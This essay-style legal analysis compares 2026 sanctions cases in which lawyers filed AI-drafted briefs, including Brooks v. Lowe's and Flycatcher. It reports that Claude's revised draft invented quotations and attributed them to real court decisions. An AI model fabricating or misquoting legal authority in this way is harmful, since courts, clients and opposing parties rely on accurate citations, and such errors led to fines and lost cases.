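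Concern for the other side does not justify such a severe result in *Flycatcher*. Flycatcher spent time and money dealing with Feldman's filings, but an award of legal fees could have made up for that. The default instead gave Flycatcher a judgment on accusations it had not proved. The judge could not have fined Affable under Rule 11 for its lawyer's legal arguments, yet she exposed it to damages for the underlying claims.

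Affable's remedy is presumably a malpractice suit, according to *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. Affable could easily show that Feldman caused the default, but it would also have to show that it could have defended itself successfully. It might also have trouble collecting damages. In October the judge reduced a much smaller award because Feldman worked alone and had limited ability to pay.

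That award was for MacMull's work uncovering and reporting the false citations. *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that he sought $43,086.59 and received $38,877.59 after a 10 percent cut to the legal fees. Those figures imply about 73 hours of work at his rate of $575 an hour. Feldman argued that the work was unnecessary, but the judge said that courts depend on lawyers to report an opponent's false citations. Eslinger (2026), reporting for Law360, adds that Feldman gave the lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect from him directly.

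Greenberg Traurig suggests such awards could encourage lawyers to check their opponents' filings, although it mistakenly calls MacMull the plaintiff's counsel in places. MacMull represented a co-defendant of Feldman's client, so the lawyer who exposed Feldman was on the same side of the suit. The February ruling named Feldman as the person sanctioned, but for eight months only his client was penalized.

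### A partial win in Louisiana

Herbert Brooks sued Lowe's, the home improvement chain, after allegedly tripping over a security cable in one of its stores. Before trial, his lawyers filed a motion in limine, a request to keep five kinds of evidence from the jury. In *Herbert Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, Judge Jerry Edwards (2026) considered each kind, then addressed the false quotations under a separate heading.

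Brooks won only a small part of what he asked for. A jury had awarded him $1.26 million in an earlier injury case, and the judge agreed to bar Lowe's from mentioning the amount. The judge left open whether Lowe's could mention the award itself, which it wanted to use to question Brooks's claimed medical costs. He put off decisions about an old arrest and Brooks's management of his diabetes until trial, and rejected the other two requests.

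Brooks's lawyers asked the judge to exclude the amount of the earlier award. They wrote in their brief that courts "consistently and uniformly" treat earlier verdict amounts as irrelevant, and cited two real decisions. The judge found nothing about earlier verdicts in either one, and the page they cited in one of them concerned sanctions. He still excluded the amount, relying on decisions from federal courts in Connecticut and Texas that supported the request.

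Brooks lost another point because of thin research. He wanted to keep the jury from hearing that his lawyers had referred him to his doctors, but cited only one case and a general rule of evidence. Lowe's cited many decisions against his position, and the judge agreed with Lowe's. None of the false quotations the judge listed concerned this point.

The brief attributed the seven false quotations to six real decisions, and it misdescribed a seventh decision without quoting it. Two quotations had a single wrong word, "policy" for "purpose" and "tortfeasor" for "defendant". Others were sentences that the cited court had not written. Every case in the brief was real, so looking up only the case names would not have caught these errors.

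Edwards ruled on the evidence motion on 7 April 2026 and gave Brooks's two lawyers 14 days to explain the quotations. He imposed the penalty on 18 May. He could separate the two decisions fairly easily because questions about what a jury may hear arise constantly, so he could find real authority to answer them. Lowe's had also supplied useful cases, including one on the arrest that he called "perfect".

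One of the lawyers, Paul Wilkins, took responsibility for filing Claude's revised draft without reading it, after his clerk had found false quotations in the first draft. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), which reproduces part of the sanctions order, the judge commended Wilkins's "candor, honesty" and his promise to have a person with a law degree check every citation. The judge still found it hard to understand why Wilkins had trusted Claude a second time. The Straits Times reported that Wilkins had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course on using AI in legal work.

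Lowe's argued that the problem went beyond Wilkins's mistake and asked the judge to extend his inquiry to the whole firm, which it accused of an "unchecked habit of misstating law", as Mealey's reported in *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm* (2026). One of Brooks's lawyers responded that the judge should ignore this unsolicited advice. Lowe's had an obvious interest in damaging the firm, and neither the published excerpts of the order nor the press account mentions a penalty for the firm.

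### Where the film school case fits

Feldman filed false citations twice more after the judge ordered him to explain the first ones. The reports on the film school case describe one bad brief, so Kleiman's case is much closer to Wilkins's than to Feldman's. Judge Blumenfeld's standing order had warned every lawyer appearing before him about AI, but that general warning was weaker than an order about a lawyer's own false citations. Wilkins's clerk had already found false quotations in the draft, so Wilkins arguably had more specific notice than Kleiman. Kleiman knew that a chatbot had written his brief but, as far as the reports show, nobody had told him that it contained a false case.

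Honesty after the discovery also separated Wilkins from Feldman. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026), whose decisions bind Judge Edwards, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 because she had not verified a reply brief drafted largely or entirely with AI and then "was not forthcoming" about it. Wilkins paid less, although the two briefs may have differed in other ways.

TheWrap did not report what Kleiman told the judge, so it is hard to tell how candid he was. He did not disclose the AI text when he filed it, but that is different from lying when a judge asks about it. His fine was five times Wilkins's. This may have been because he was less forthcoming, or because Judge Blumenfeld thought it worse to break a standing order and file a brief without reading all of it.

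A lawyer's evasion and repeated errors do not always lose the client the case, either. *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York State Bar Association article, compares *Flycatcher* with another New York case, *LeTennier*, and finds that the lawyers behaved similarly. The lawyer in *LeTennier* had to pay $5,000 over the AI errors, and the lawyer and client each had to pay another $2,500 for a frivolous appeal. The outcome for a client therefore depends partly on which judge hears the case.

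Judge Failla's finding of bad faith is the part of *Flycatcher* that might apply most directly to Kleiman, because it covered Feldman's first brief as well as the two he filed after her warnings. But Judge Failla had three filings and Feldman's sworn testimony to consider, and the published quotations from Judge Blumenfeld contain no finding of bad faith. Even in New York, a single brief might have led only to a fine.

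The judge in the film school case dealt with the misconduct much as the Louisiana judge did. According to press accounts, Judge Blumenfeld fined the lawyer and dismissed the claims on legal grounds, mainly that they were too old. But Brooks had at least one request that real decisions plainly supported. The relators' argument on the time limit was less certain, and a judge could not settle it with a familiar rule of evidence.

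The relators, Phillips and Chaib, also had more to lose from an ordinary ruling than Brooks or Affable did. They were opposing a motion to dismiss, so the judge could end their suit without punishing them. If Judge Edwards had rejected all of Brooks's motion, the jury would have heard more damaging evidence, but the suit would have continued. If Judge Failla had only denied Affable's motion, the company could have kept defending itself, so it took a punishment to end its case.
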